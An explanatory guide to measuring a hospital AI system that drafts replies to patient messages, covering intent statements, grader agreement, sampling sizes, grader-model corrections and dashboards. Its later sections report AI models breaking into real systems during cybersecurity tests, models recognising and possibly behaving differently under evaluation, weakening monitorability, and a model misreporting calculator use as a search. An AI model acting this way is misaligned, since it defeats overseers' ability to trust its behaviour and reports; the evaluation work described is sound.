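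The same experiment shows why the hospital needs a line on consistency. The researchers rewrote the cases, for instance to make the patient sound more emotional. On the original cases, GPT-4o gave the right advice slightly more often than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points when patients used more colourful language. A rewrite might change something that matters medically, so the researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. The hospital can run a similar test by rewriting or translating its own messages and having a physician confirm that each new version describes the same condition as the original.

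The line on equal treatment covers only urgent messages, so that differences in how ill the two groups are when they write don't distort the comparison. The hospital should also name the groups it will compare before it sees any results, so that nobody can choose the comparison that looks best.

Trauma surgeons have long worked with tolerances for both kinds of triage error. The American College of Surgeons suggests accepting 5% undertriage, where severely injured patients do not get the full trauma response, and 25% to 35% overtriage, where patients get it needlessly, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. The hospital's 10% tolerance for missed urgency is twice the surgeons' figure. Having a nurse read each draft before sending it is a weak defence of the higher tolerance, given the experiments on case-by-case review.

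Avoiding one missed patient can require many needless alarms. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that a Swiss trauma centre would have had 257 fewer needless alarms and eight more missed patients if it had stopped calling the trauma team for car and truck passengers on the basis of the accident alone. Anyone who accepts that change is treating one missed patient as less bad than 32 needless alarms. It may also be impossible to meet both limits at once. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that no inclusive trauma system keeps undertriage within the recommended limits while holding overtriage to an acceptable level.

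The hospital therefore has to decide which limit to relax when the system cannot meet both. For example, it might hold missed urgency at 10%, let needless urgency rise to 12%, and ask the clinic's management for more same-day appointments. If the hospital doesn't write this decision down, whoever grades the drafts will make it instead, perhaps without noticing. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) had six language models compare pairs of answers on five criteria and told them to declare the result undecided whenever each answer was better on something. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when the instructions did not cover trade-offs, even the much stronger GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8%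 of 400 conflicts. A more capable grader follows a priority rule better, but it cannot apply the hospital's priorities if nobody has written them down.

The last thing to check is whether the lines cover the risks that worry people most. The four lines above don't, because none of them covers a draft that recommends a dangerous dose. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes a free tool from NHS England for finding such gaps. Users list their risks and requirements, and the tool shows which ones their chosen checks don't cover.

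### Standards that shift during grading

The physicians who wrote these lines will probably want to change them as soon as they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who built products on language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, writes automatic checks for them, and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. In the standard task, a language model had picked out names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

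Five of the nine participants changed their standards while grading. They added criteria when they met new kinds of error and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards *criteria drift* and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before judging some outputs.

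That study was small, and its participants were developers doing a low-stakes task. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also found criteria drift among specialists in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They found that once people had seen an output, their criteria converged on features it happened to contain. The hospital's statement could therefore be incomplete. If no draft includes instructions for patients who get worse overnight, physicians who build their criteria from the drafts may never think to require them.

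Some drift in the criteria reflects learning, as when a nurse notices that the drafts include "monitor the wound" without listing what to look for, and adds that as a criterion. But people can also get used to what the system does. Suppose 60 of the month's 200 missed-urgency replies concern patients whose wounds are redder but who have no fever. After reading dozens of these replies, a physician may start to feel that "within a few days" is normal and take redness off the list of urgent signs. The missed-urgency rate then falls from 2% of all replies to 1.4%, even though patients are no safer.

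The physicians can revise the standard for a while and then freeze it. They write a first version before they read any drafts, so that the drafts do not limit what they ask for. They then grade a first batch. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. If failures are rare, the hospital would need more, including plenty of borderline cases. Next, the physicians revise the statement, noting the reason for each change, and freeze it with a date and version number. Finally, they regrade the first batch under the frozen version, without looking at their old grades. Otherwise, the early and later grades would reflect different standards, and comparing them could show a trend that isn't there. Later revisions are fine as long as someone regrades a sample of the older drafts each time.

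People can apply the same written text differently over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would come back. The agreement between a person's two ratings was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, so the group did not clearly become more lenient. Physicians may well be more consistent, because whether a draft urges same-day care is a less vague question than whether a research idea is good. The hospital can check by mixing 20 drafts with settled grades into each month's reading without telling the readers. Because those drafts stay the same, any change in their grades comes from the readers rather than the system.

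### Measuring agreement between two experts

Before relying on a frozen statement, the hospital should check that two people who apply it separately reach the same grades. Suppose two physicians each grade the same 200 drafts, chosen to include many borderline messages:

| | B: failure | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: failure | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A: acceptable | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

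They agree on 186 drafts, or 93%. That sounds excellent, but both of them pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most drafts even if they failed drafts at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Physician A fails 6% of the drafts and B fails 7%. By chance, both would fail a draft 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.4% of the time and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.93 = 87.4% of the time, so p<sub>e</sub> is about 0.878. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

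In the Policy Maps study, two of the paper's authors sorted cases into concepts and reached 0.79 with each other, and 0.67 and 0.73 with the language model. In another study, three language models agreed on 80% of their labels where chance predicted 65%, which gives a kappa of 0.43. The physicians' 93% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42, so it is hardly better than those models' 80%. Kappa also depends on how common failures are, so the physicians should not compare their 0.42 directly with a figure from a random sample. The table may be more useful to them than kappa, because it shows that of the 20 drafts that either physician failed, both failed only six.

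### When experts disagree about the intent

The next step is to read the 14 drafts on which the physicians disagreed. Suppose nine of them concern wounds that are redder without fever, and the physicians disagreed because they read "spreading redness" differently. If the hospital rules that these nine drafts are failures and both physicians regrade accordingly, kappa rises to 0.84. The failure rate in the batch also rises, from 6% or 7% to about 9%, although the drafts have not changed.

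Unclear wording explains only some disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the source of the 80% figure above, mainly examines 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to AI answers to health questions. The physicians graded against written criteria but still disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely help, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. That is a reason to show graders the patient's chart, but doing so won't remove most disagreements, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest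 was specific to particular cases in ways the researchers could not predict.

Language models can help find unclear wording before physicians spend time on it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's model specification, the company's document on how its models should behave. The three agreed only moderately (0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders), and many of their disagreements came from reading the same principle differently. The hospital can have several models grade its drafts against the statement and use the drafts they disagree on to help find sentences in the statement that need work.

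Sometimes the physicians understand the statement the same way and still disagree. Physician A wants every patient with a reddening wound seen today, and B thinks this would fill the clinic with healthy people and delay care for sicker ones. A better definition won't settle that, and a compromise between their grades would reflect a standard neither of them holds. Someone responsible for both safety and capacity, such as the medical director, has to choose.

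Legal systems have old methods for keeping such choices consistent. Agencies refine vague laws, courts follow precedent, and legislatures record why they passed a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing these methods for AI. It tests two such methods, rewriting ambiguous rules and adding instructions on how to interpret them, with a panel of language models and 5,000 real conversations. Both made the panel's judgements more consistent, though models can agree with each other and still misread what an expert meant. The hospital could log each ruling with the drafts that prompted it, the reason and any dissent, and treat past rulings as precedents.

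The director may also decide that either answer is acceptable for some messages. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a label onto an indeterminate case hides a value judgement and ends a discussion that might have improved the categories. A third grade, "disputed", avoids this. Before any ruling, the physicians in the table could report that 3% of the drafts fail both of their standards and 10% fail at least one, which is more informative for the director than an average of 6.5%.

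### Judgement that resists writing

Many experienced clinicians would object that the most valuable part of their judgement won't fit into rules. A nurse may feel that a message sounds wrong without being able to point to a warning sign. Some evidence supports this objection. Shankar and colleagues found that participants held unstated criteria that the automatic checks could not match. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that teachers often grade essays by expectations that go beyond the rubric they show to students. But in the assignment it used, the instructor had a second, private rubric, so those expectations could be written down.

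Experts also reveal criteria they have not listed when they comment on a text. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that drafts a rubric from experts' margin comments, then refines it. When the results were compared with reference rubrics in six fields, refinement had improved coverage in five and reduced it in none, but it had also introduced slightly more inappropriate criteria on average. A physician who can't say what makes a draft bad may still be able to mark up 30 bad drafts, and a colleague can turn her comments into rules.

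*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Twenty clinicians compared AI-written notes of the same patient visit, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria to explain the difference. A language model then scored both notes three times using the rubric. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed.

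The failures do not prove that the clinicians' judgement could not be put into words, because some pairs of notes hardly differed. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". A pass doesn't prove much either, since the criteria only have to separate the clinician's favourite note from the one she liked least. Two clinicians' rubrics for the same visit often ranked ten notes quite differently, with typical correlations between 0.38 and 0.57. The clinicians found treatment plans, who was speaking, and patients' emotions the hardest to turn into criteria. The company that makes the note-writing system paid for the study.

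The objection is partly right, but an intent statement only has to make clear what counts as a failure, not reproduce a clinician's reasoning. Where a definition won't work, it can use examples. The hospital could add a line for messages that "a triage nurse would want seen today", attach 20 graded messages instead of a list of signs, and give the line a rate and a tolerance like any other. Nurses would still judge the messages. If two nurses who have studied the same examples cannot agree on new messages, the hospital cannot use their instinct to measure the system, though it may still be worth following for an individual patient.

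## Deciding which outputs to read and how many

The intent statement allows 100 missed-urgency replies a month, and someone has to read drafts to check whether the model stays within that limit. Suppose a physician needs three minutes to read a patient's message and the draft, check the chart and grade the draft. Reading all 10,000 drafts would take 500 hours a month, the working time of about three physicians. The hospital will therefore read a few hundred, and what it can conclude depends on how many it reads and how it picks them.

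### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every draft has the same chance of selection. The physician has a computer pick 200 drafts from the month's full log. She grades them as the model wrote them, because nurses will have corrected some before sending them. Messages that have waited over a weekend may differ from the rest, so she doesn't just take the first 200 on a Monday morning, though that would be easier.

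A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often a fault occurs, even a fault that nobody thought to look for. But the physician spends most of the time reading replies to routine messages. Only about 20 of the 200 drafts answer urgent messages, and about four of those miss the urgency. The miss rate is therefore about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42%, so the physician still can't tell whether the system is within its 10% tolerance.

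To take a stratified sample, the physician divides the drafts into groups, or strata, and samples each group at random. Suppose a keyword program puts 1,500 messages in a "possibly urgent" group, and the drafts for these include 180 of the month's 200 missed-urgency replies. The drafts for the other 8,500 messages include the remaining 20. If she reads 100 drafts from each group, she will usually find about 12 failures in the first and none in the second. She then weights each group's failure rate by its share of all messages. On average, this gives 0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × 0.24%, or 2%. Without the weights, she would report 12 failures in 200, or 6%, three times the true rate.

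Those ten hours of reading give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 480 drafts, which would take 24 hours. The saving depends on how well the program sorts the messages. The physician also can't skip the second group, because even if 100 drafts from it contained no failures, its failure rate could still be 3%, or about 255 missed-urgency replies a month.

Strata also help with comparisons between groups of patients. If Spanish speakers send 100 urgent messages a month, a random sample of 200 drafts will include replies to about two of those messages. If the messages have their own stratum, the physician could read all 100 drafts in five hours. Even then, distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 430 urgent messages in each language, or more than four months of Spanish messages. The hospital should probably judge its equal-treatment line two or three times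 a year rather than monthly.

Targeted sampling means reading the outputs that seem likely to have problems, such as drafts that led to complaints or that nurses rewrote heavily. It's often the fastest way to find a fault and learn what it looks like, but it can't show how common the fault is. Suppose the physician reads 100 heavily rewritten drafts and finds 30 missed-urgency replies. That 30% depends on which drafts the nurses chose to rewrite, so if they start rewriting more drafts for tone, it will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

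Targeted samples can even be misleading about whether a fault is becoming more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave once released. They compared forecasts based on a uniform sample of real conversations with forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The targeted prompts did so in seven of 13, about the rate expected from guessing.

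A targeted search that finds little is also weak evidence that there is little to find, because it covers only where people thought to look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no further incidents as severe. The wider search is much better evidence that little else was there, although it still depends on the scan recognising signs of internet access.

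The hospital can use both random and targeted samples if it keeps them separate. With 20 hours a month, the physician could read 300 drafts chosen at random and 100 chosen because they seemed suspicious, and calculate rates only from the 300.

### How many drafts to read

Suppose the physician reads 200 random drafts and finds no missed-urgency replies. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean sample of n drafts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. She can find the highest rate that is still plausible by setting that chance to 5%:

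(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 200 drafts, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. A clean sample is therefore compatible with about 150 missed-urgency replies a month, though most people trust small samples too much and will find it more reassuring than they should. If she misses 30% of failures, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, her 200 readings are equivalent to only 140 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 2.1%.

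The same formula gives the number of drafts someone must read without finding an error to rule out a particular error rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 3/0.001, or 3,000 drafts, which is 150 hours of reading. Ruling out a dangerous dose that appears in one draft in 5,000 takes 15,000 drafts, more than the hospital produces in a month. Random reading can't rule out errors that rare quickly enough, so the hospital needs targeted searches, such as a program that checks every dose mentioned in a draft.

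Comparing two periods takes more reading than most people expect, because chance affects both samples. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of drafts needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% *significance*, a one-in-twenty risk of announcing a change when there wasn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, a four-in-five chance of detecting the change if it is real. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 drafts in each period.

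| What the physician wants to know | Random drafts to read | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below 1.5%? (if she finds no failures) | 200 | 10 |
| Is the rate below 0.1%? (if she finds no failures) | 3,000 | 150 |
| What is the rate, to within one percentage point, if it is near 2%? | 750 | 38 |
| Has the rate risen from 2% to 4% since an earlier period? | 1,140 in each period | 57 + 57 |
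| Has the rate risen from 2% to 3% since an earlier period? | 3,820 in each period | 191 + 191 |
| Is the rate above a fixed standard of 2%, if it is really 4%? | 390 | 20 |

A hospital that reads 200 drafts a month and compares each month with the last has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 2% to 4%. As the last row shows, comparing this month with the intent statement takes about a third as many readings as a month-to-month comparison needs in each month, because a standard written in advance has no sampling error. The figure of 390 readings also assumes that the physician is testing only for an increase.

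### Stopping early

A physician who plans to read 390 drafts will look at her tally along the way. If she tests for a problem each time and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, she will raise too many false alarms, because every test is another chance for one. With five equally spaced looks at the growing sample, a system whose rate hasn't changed will trigger an alarm about 14% of the time, and with ten looks about 19%. The risk grows faster when each month's sample is tested separately. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, which is one reason to set the limits on a control chart wider than the 5% level would.

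One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With five looks, requiring significance at about the 1.6% level each time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. With the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the reader can instead check after every draft. To decide between rates of 2% and 4%, the physician starts at zero, subtracts 1 point for each sound draft and adds 34 for each missed-urgency reply. She stops and concludes that the rate is nearer 4% if the score reaches 134, or nearer 2% if it falls to −76.

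The points for each result depend on how much more likely it is at one failure rate than at the other. A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, while a sound draft is only slightly less likely. The stopping thresholds allow about a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real doubling. On average, the physician would read roughly 210 drafts if the rate were 2% and 240 if it were 4%, instead of 390. She needs to plan for some runs being much longer.

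Stopping early means fewer outputs to read, but it distorts the estimated failure rate. Reading is more likely to stop after a chance run of failures, so the rate measured when an alarm occurs tends to be too high. If the medical director wants to know how large the problem is, the physician should draw a fresh sample of fixed size.

### Correcting a grader model's count

A grader model is a language model that scores another model's outputs so that people only have to read some of them. It could grade all 10,000 drafts overnight. But even a fairly good grader will give a badly wrong failure rate when failures are rare.

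Let θ be the true rate of missed-urgency replies and f the share of all drafts that the grader flags. Let t be the share of true failures it catches, and w the share of sound drafts it wrongly flags. Flags come from both kinds of draft, so

f = tθ + w(1 − θ)

If the true failure rate is 2%, a grader that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts will flag f = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.016 + 0.049 = 6.5% of drafts. If the true failure rate doubled to 4%, f would rise only to 8%. If the model stopped making the error, the grader would still flag 5% of drafts.

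Rearranging the equation recovers the true rate. Subtracting w from both sides gives f − w = θ(t − w), and so

θ = (f − w) / (t − w)

In the hospital, (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02. This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. The correction works only if the grader flags a larger share of failures than of sound drafts.

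The hospital has to estimate t and w by having physicians grade some of the same drafts, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a confidence interval that allows for this. Its variance is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² w(1 − w)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − w)²

where n is the number of drafts the grader scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty drafts that the physicians have graded too. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did. Grading all 10,000 drafts shrinks the first term to almost nothing, but the other two depend on the physicians' reading.

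With 200 random drafts, about 196 sound and four faulty, the formula gives the hospital a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points on either side of 2%. If the physicians ignored the grader and counted the failures in those 200 drafts, the margin would be about 1.9 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise because false flags outnumber true ones three to one, and a small error in w changes the estimate a lot.

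Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader beats a human count based on the same number of expert labels. It does best when failures and successes are about equally common and the grader is accurate. None of the seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, would have beaten the human votes, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The hospital's failures are rare, which is a hard case for any grader.

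A grader's advertised accuracy can hide this difficulty. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests an automated grader on 200 responses that one of the researchers had scored. The grader caught 76% of the failures, and 81.1% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that almost half of the responses were failures and that the grader wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound ones. If it had the same error rates in the hospital, where only 2% of drafts are failures, it would flag about 1,750 drafts a month, and only about 9% of those flags would be correct.

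Estimating t is also hard, because a random sample of 200 drafts contains only about four failures. One shortcut is to damage sound drafts on purpose and see whether the grader's scores fall. Dejl and Pearson did this by having a model rephrase AI-written clinical notes harmlessly, change them slightly or change them seriously. Scores from the best language-model graders had an average correlation of 0.999 with the amount of damage, compared with 0.05 to 0.43 for measures based mostly on word overlap. The hospital could delete the urgent advice from 100 sound drafts and count how many the grader flags. However, a deliberate deletion may be easier to detect than the model's own failures, so the result is probably an upper limit on t.

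Using failures that people have already found has the same weakness, since those may be the ones that are easy to spot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used examples of AI models cheating that its staff had identified by hand to estimate how often a grader missed cheating. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

### Combining a few expert labels with many model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the experts' count and uses the grader only to adjust it. The physicians grade a random sample, the grader scores every draft, and the estimate is

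θ = (experts' failure rate in the sample) + λ × (grader's flag rate in the month − grader's flag rate in the sample)

where λ sets how much weight the grader gets. Suppose the physicians find four failures in their 200 drafts, or 2%, and the grader flags 14 of the same drafts, or 7%, against 6.5% for the whole month. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged drafts than usual, so it probably contained slightly more failures as well. With λ at 1, the estimate falls to 1.5%. With λ at 0.24, which is about the best value for this grader, it falls only to 1.9%.

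*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains why the method is safe in principle. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased, because the same bias affects both the sample and the month, so it cancels out. A well-chosen λ also guarantees that the estimate is at least as precise as the experts' count alone, because setting λ to 0 gives that count.

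Unlike bias, precision depends on λ. For the hospital's grader, setting λ to 1 would widen the margin of error from 1.9 points to about 3.2. The next table shows the margins with the best λ and with the Rogan–Gladen correction, for this grader and a better one. All these margins are for a true rate of 2% and 200 random drafts graded by the physicians.

| Method | Grader catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | Grader catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% |
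|---|---|---|
| Experts' count alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.2 points | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 points | ±1.3 points |

The first grader saves the physicians almost no reading. With the second, 200 readings are about as informative as 450 without a grader. Most of the improvement comes from fewer false flags, so a hospital choosing between graders for this purpose should compare w before t.

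A good grader can also reduce the reading needed to compare two periods. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that match the ordinary ones when the grader is uninformative. By the same reasoning, the number of drafts needed in each period to tell 2% from 4% would fall from 1,140 to about 870 with the first grader and about 420 with the second. Reading time per period would fall from 57 hours to about 44 and 21 hours, respectively.

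The physicians can save more time by reading mainly the drafts that the grader is unsure about. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that samples expert labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty and then reweights the results. The hospital can still calculate a rate from this targeted sample because it knows each draft's chance of selection. A failure in a draft that had a one-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 failures. The physicians must therefore give every draft some chance of selection, including those the grader confidently passes, and finding a single failure among those by chance can change the estimate substantially.

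### When the corrections fail

Reusing old expert labels saves money, but it can miss a change in the failure rate, depending on the method. Suppose the hospital's physicians grade a sample in March, when the true failure rate is 2%, and grade nothing in April, when it rises to 4% and the share of outputs the grader flags rises from 6.5% to 8%. Prediction-powered inference with March's labels and λ at 0.24 gives about 2.4% for April, so it misses most of the increase. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75, or exactly 4%. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in simulations. Prediction-powered inference requires the grader's average error to stay the same, and that average changes when failures become more common. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only t and w to stay the same.

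But t and w can change as well, especially when the hospital changes the model that writes the drafts. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested graders on two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. He measured each grader by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or t − w. A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a useless one has a J of 0. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for the other's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison could rank the worse model higher with high confidence.

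The same thing could happen in the hospital after an update. Suppose the new drafting model misses urgency in subtler ways, so the grader catches only 40% of its failures, and the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The grader then flags 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97, or 6.05% of drafts. Using the grader's old error rates, the corrected figure is (0.0605 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1.4%. The hospital would conclude that the model had improved when it had become more dangerous. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison between them.

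Researchers sometimes have to apply error rates measured on one group of items to a different group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The expert-labelled set contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the error rates held for those pairs.

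A grader's accuracy can also vary within a single month. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding model labels can worsen an estimate when the labels are much less accurate for some cases than for others. A grader could be good on English drafts and poor on Spanish ones, and an overall J would average the two. The hospital can check for this by having physicians grade a sample in each language.

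No formula can correct the results of a grader that flags nothing, because its flagged rate is zero whether the system has no defects or hundreds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality gate on an ordering assistant for food and drink brands. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. By the rule of three, catching none of 23 is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 13%.

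The grader behind the gate had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations in a later set. But its scoring sheet had only three categories, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate anyway, since the company had set it up to react only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The remedy takes little effort. Before relying on a grader, the hospital should make sure that its scoring sheet has a category for each line of the intent statement, and test it with a few known failures to check that they reach the physician.

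### Live outputs and test outputs

The hospital could avoid some of this work by writing 500 test messages with known answers and running them through the model whenever it changes. Tests like these are the only practical way to check rare emergencies, or to see whether a change of tone alters the advice. But the hospital can't assume the failure rate will be the same on real messages, because clinicians tend to write tidy test messages with a single complaint, while a real patient may mention the red wound in the last line of a request for a repeat prescription.

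Another difficulty is that some recent models suspect when they are being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

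OpenAI researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour, though a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where a grader judged that the model's internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Nobody can correct a test result for the effect without knowing its size and direction.

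These were safety tests of a frontier model, and a hospital's drafting model may not identify inputs as possible tests. Still, reading drafts from real use largely avoids the problem, and the hospital has 10,000 of them a month.

Before an update goes live, the hospital has no real outputs to read, but it can replay real messages through the new model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They took recent conversations, removed the old model's last response, had the new model write one instead, and graded the results. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same as for real traffic (5.4%), while it labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations.

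The forecasts were useful but uneven. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, mostly because many rates barely moved. They did better on the categories that changed substantially, which matter most when deciding whether to release an update.

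The hospital could replay last month's messages through the updated model and have a physician grade a random sample of the new drafts before any patient receives one. OpenAI could not measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the hospital could measure only misbehaviour that is much more common than that. If the new model recommended a dangerous dose in one draft in 5,000, a replay of all 10,000 messages would have a 14% chance of producing no such draft. After launch, the physician should grade a fresh random sample of live drafts under the same version of the intent statement, because patients may write differently to the new model, which the replay can't show.

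## Building and reading dashboards

Suppose the hospital pays for 25 hours of expert reading a week, enough to grade 500 randomly chosen drafts. After four weeks it has 2,000 grades, and the medical director has perhaps ten minutes to look at them. Her conclusions will depend a good deal on how the grades are presented.

### What the display needs

The vendor's own dashboard probably shows response times and outages, which don't help here. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit AI systems in use. They point out that a model can get worse when its inputs change while memory use and other technical measures stay normal. The director needs the lines of the intent statement with the month's results beside them:

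| Line | Failures and divisor | Rate (95% interval) | Intended | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgency | 41 of 200 urgent messages | 20.5% (15% to 27%) | 5% | 10% |
| – in English | 35 of 180 | 19% (14% to 26%) | 5% | 10% |
| – in Spanish | 6 of 20 | 30% (15% to 52%) | 5% | 10% |
| Needless urgency | 96 of 1,800 other messages | 5.3% (4.4% to 6.5%) | 5% | 8% |

A dashboard should show each count alongside the total it is divided by. The same 41 replies that missed a message's urgency are 20.5% of the replies to urgent messages but only 2% of all the graded drafts.

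The intervals show how far she can rely on each rate. For missed urgency, even the lower end of the interval is above the tolerance, so she doesn't need to wait for more data. The gap between Spanish and English is about 11 points, twice what the hospital allows, but it is based on 20 Spanish messages and could easily be due to chance. The display should mark that gap "too few to judge" instead of colouring it red or green, and the physicians should grade more Spanish drafts.

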